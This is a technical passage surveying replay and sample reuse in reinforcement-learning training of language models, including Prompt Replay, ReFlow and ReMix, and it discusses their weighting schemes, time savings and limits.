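A different kind of weight can allow far more reuse. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) reports largely stable training with 24 updates on the same batch. It trains diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. Its importance weights compare a target distribution with the policy that wrote the answers. They don't depend on the current policy, so they don't become more extreme as it changes.

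Preference losses may be closer to this case than to GRPO, since DPO with a fixed reference and Trajectory Balance also fit the policy to a fixed solution. But stable weights don't prevent overfitting, and overfitting probably explains why Zephyr got much worse in the DICE experiments after repeated training on its original preference pairs.

### Replaying the problems instead of the answers

*Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) avoids stale answers by storing only the problems, and the policy writes 16 new answers each time a problem is reused. The buffer favours problems that the policy solves about half the time, which give GRPO the strongest signal. For a success rate p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. At least ten steps must pass before a problem is reused, and it can be reused up to 15 times. Replayed problems fill up to three quarters of each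 batch.

Accuracy at first rose faster with replay than without it, but then levelled off, and the runs without replay caught up. Baroian and Berger attribute this to overly aggressive settings. Every answer was newly generated, so stale answers can't explain why the early advantage disappeared. Too little variety in the problems is a plausible cause, and a buffer of stored responses also repeats its prompts. Reuse might therefore still be limited even with a perfect correction for the age of the responses.

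Baroian and Berger also warn that Qwen2.5-Math models can improve with spurious rewards, and that what worked on the 1.5B version didn't carry over to other model families. μ-GRPO's tests of different intervals and clipping limits all used the 7B version, so they need repeating on another model.

### The time saved on generation

Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *ReFlow* that generation can take around 80 per cent of training time. Suppose a step takes 80 seconds to generate a batch and 20 to train on it. If half the batch comes from a buffer, the step takes 60 seconds instead of 100. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* concludes that using only fresh samples is suboptimal when generation takes a lot of compute.

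Reusing answers is a saving only if the policy still learns as much per step. In a test on Qwen3 4B, reusing a fixed share of the previous step's answers slowed learning and lowered final performance. ReFlow reuses answers more cautiously, filling at most half of each batch with them, taking them only from the latest two versions of the policy, and halving their weight in the loss. When half the batch is replayed, those answers have 0.25/(0.5 + 0.25), or a third, of the total weight.

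Tian, Su and colleagues also derive the share of weight that minimises a bound on the error of the gradient:

share = V_new/(V_new + V_old + B²)

V_new and V_old are the variances of the gradient estimates from new and replayed answers, and B is the largest bias that replay can introduce. When the two variances are equal, the best share of replay is a half if there is no bias and a quarter if B² is twice the variance. The best share is always above zero under this formula, but the formula assumes that the errors of the two estimates are uncorrelated. This assumption is doubtful when earlier updates on the replayed answers have already shaped the current policy.

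ReFlow processed up to 2.06 times as many tokens per second as other systems, with similar training rewards at each step. On Qwen3 8B, the training GPUs were idle 15.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55.8 per cent in an asynchronous system without replay. But the token count includes replayed tokens. ReFlow also schedules generation better and moves GPUs between generation and training as needed, and the experiments don't include ReFlow without replay, so replay's share of the gain is unknown.

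*Squeeze the Soaked Sponge* reports much larger savings in samples. Its method, ReMix, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to an average of 64.39 per cent on five mathematics tests with 11,000 generated answers. ReMix models used 30 to 450 times fewer answers than recent models from other groups, but those models presumably also differ in their starting points and training data, so this isn't a controlled measurement of reuse. The paper also found that the policy's checking of its own reasoning can collapse when training is severely off-policy.

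Replay often saves less time in preference learning than in reasoning training because generation takes up less of each step. In the asynchronous RLHF experiment with an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, generation took 21 of the 54 seconds in a synchronous step. Replaying half the responses would have cut the step by about 19 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the reasoning example. With generation and training running at the same time, the 33 seconds of training determined the length of the step, so replay would have saved almost no time unless some of the generation GPUs could have been moved to training.
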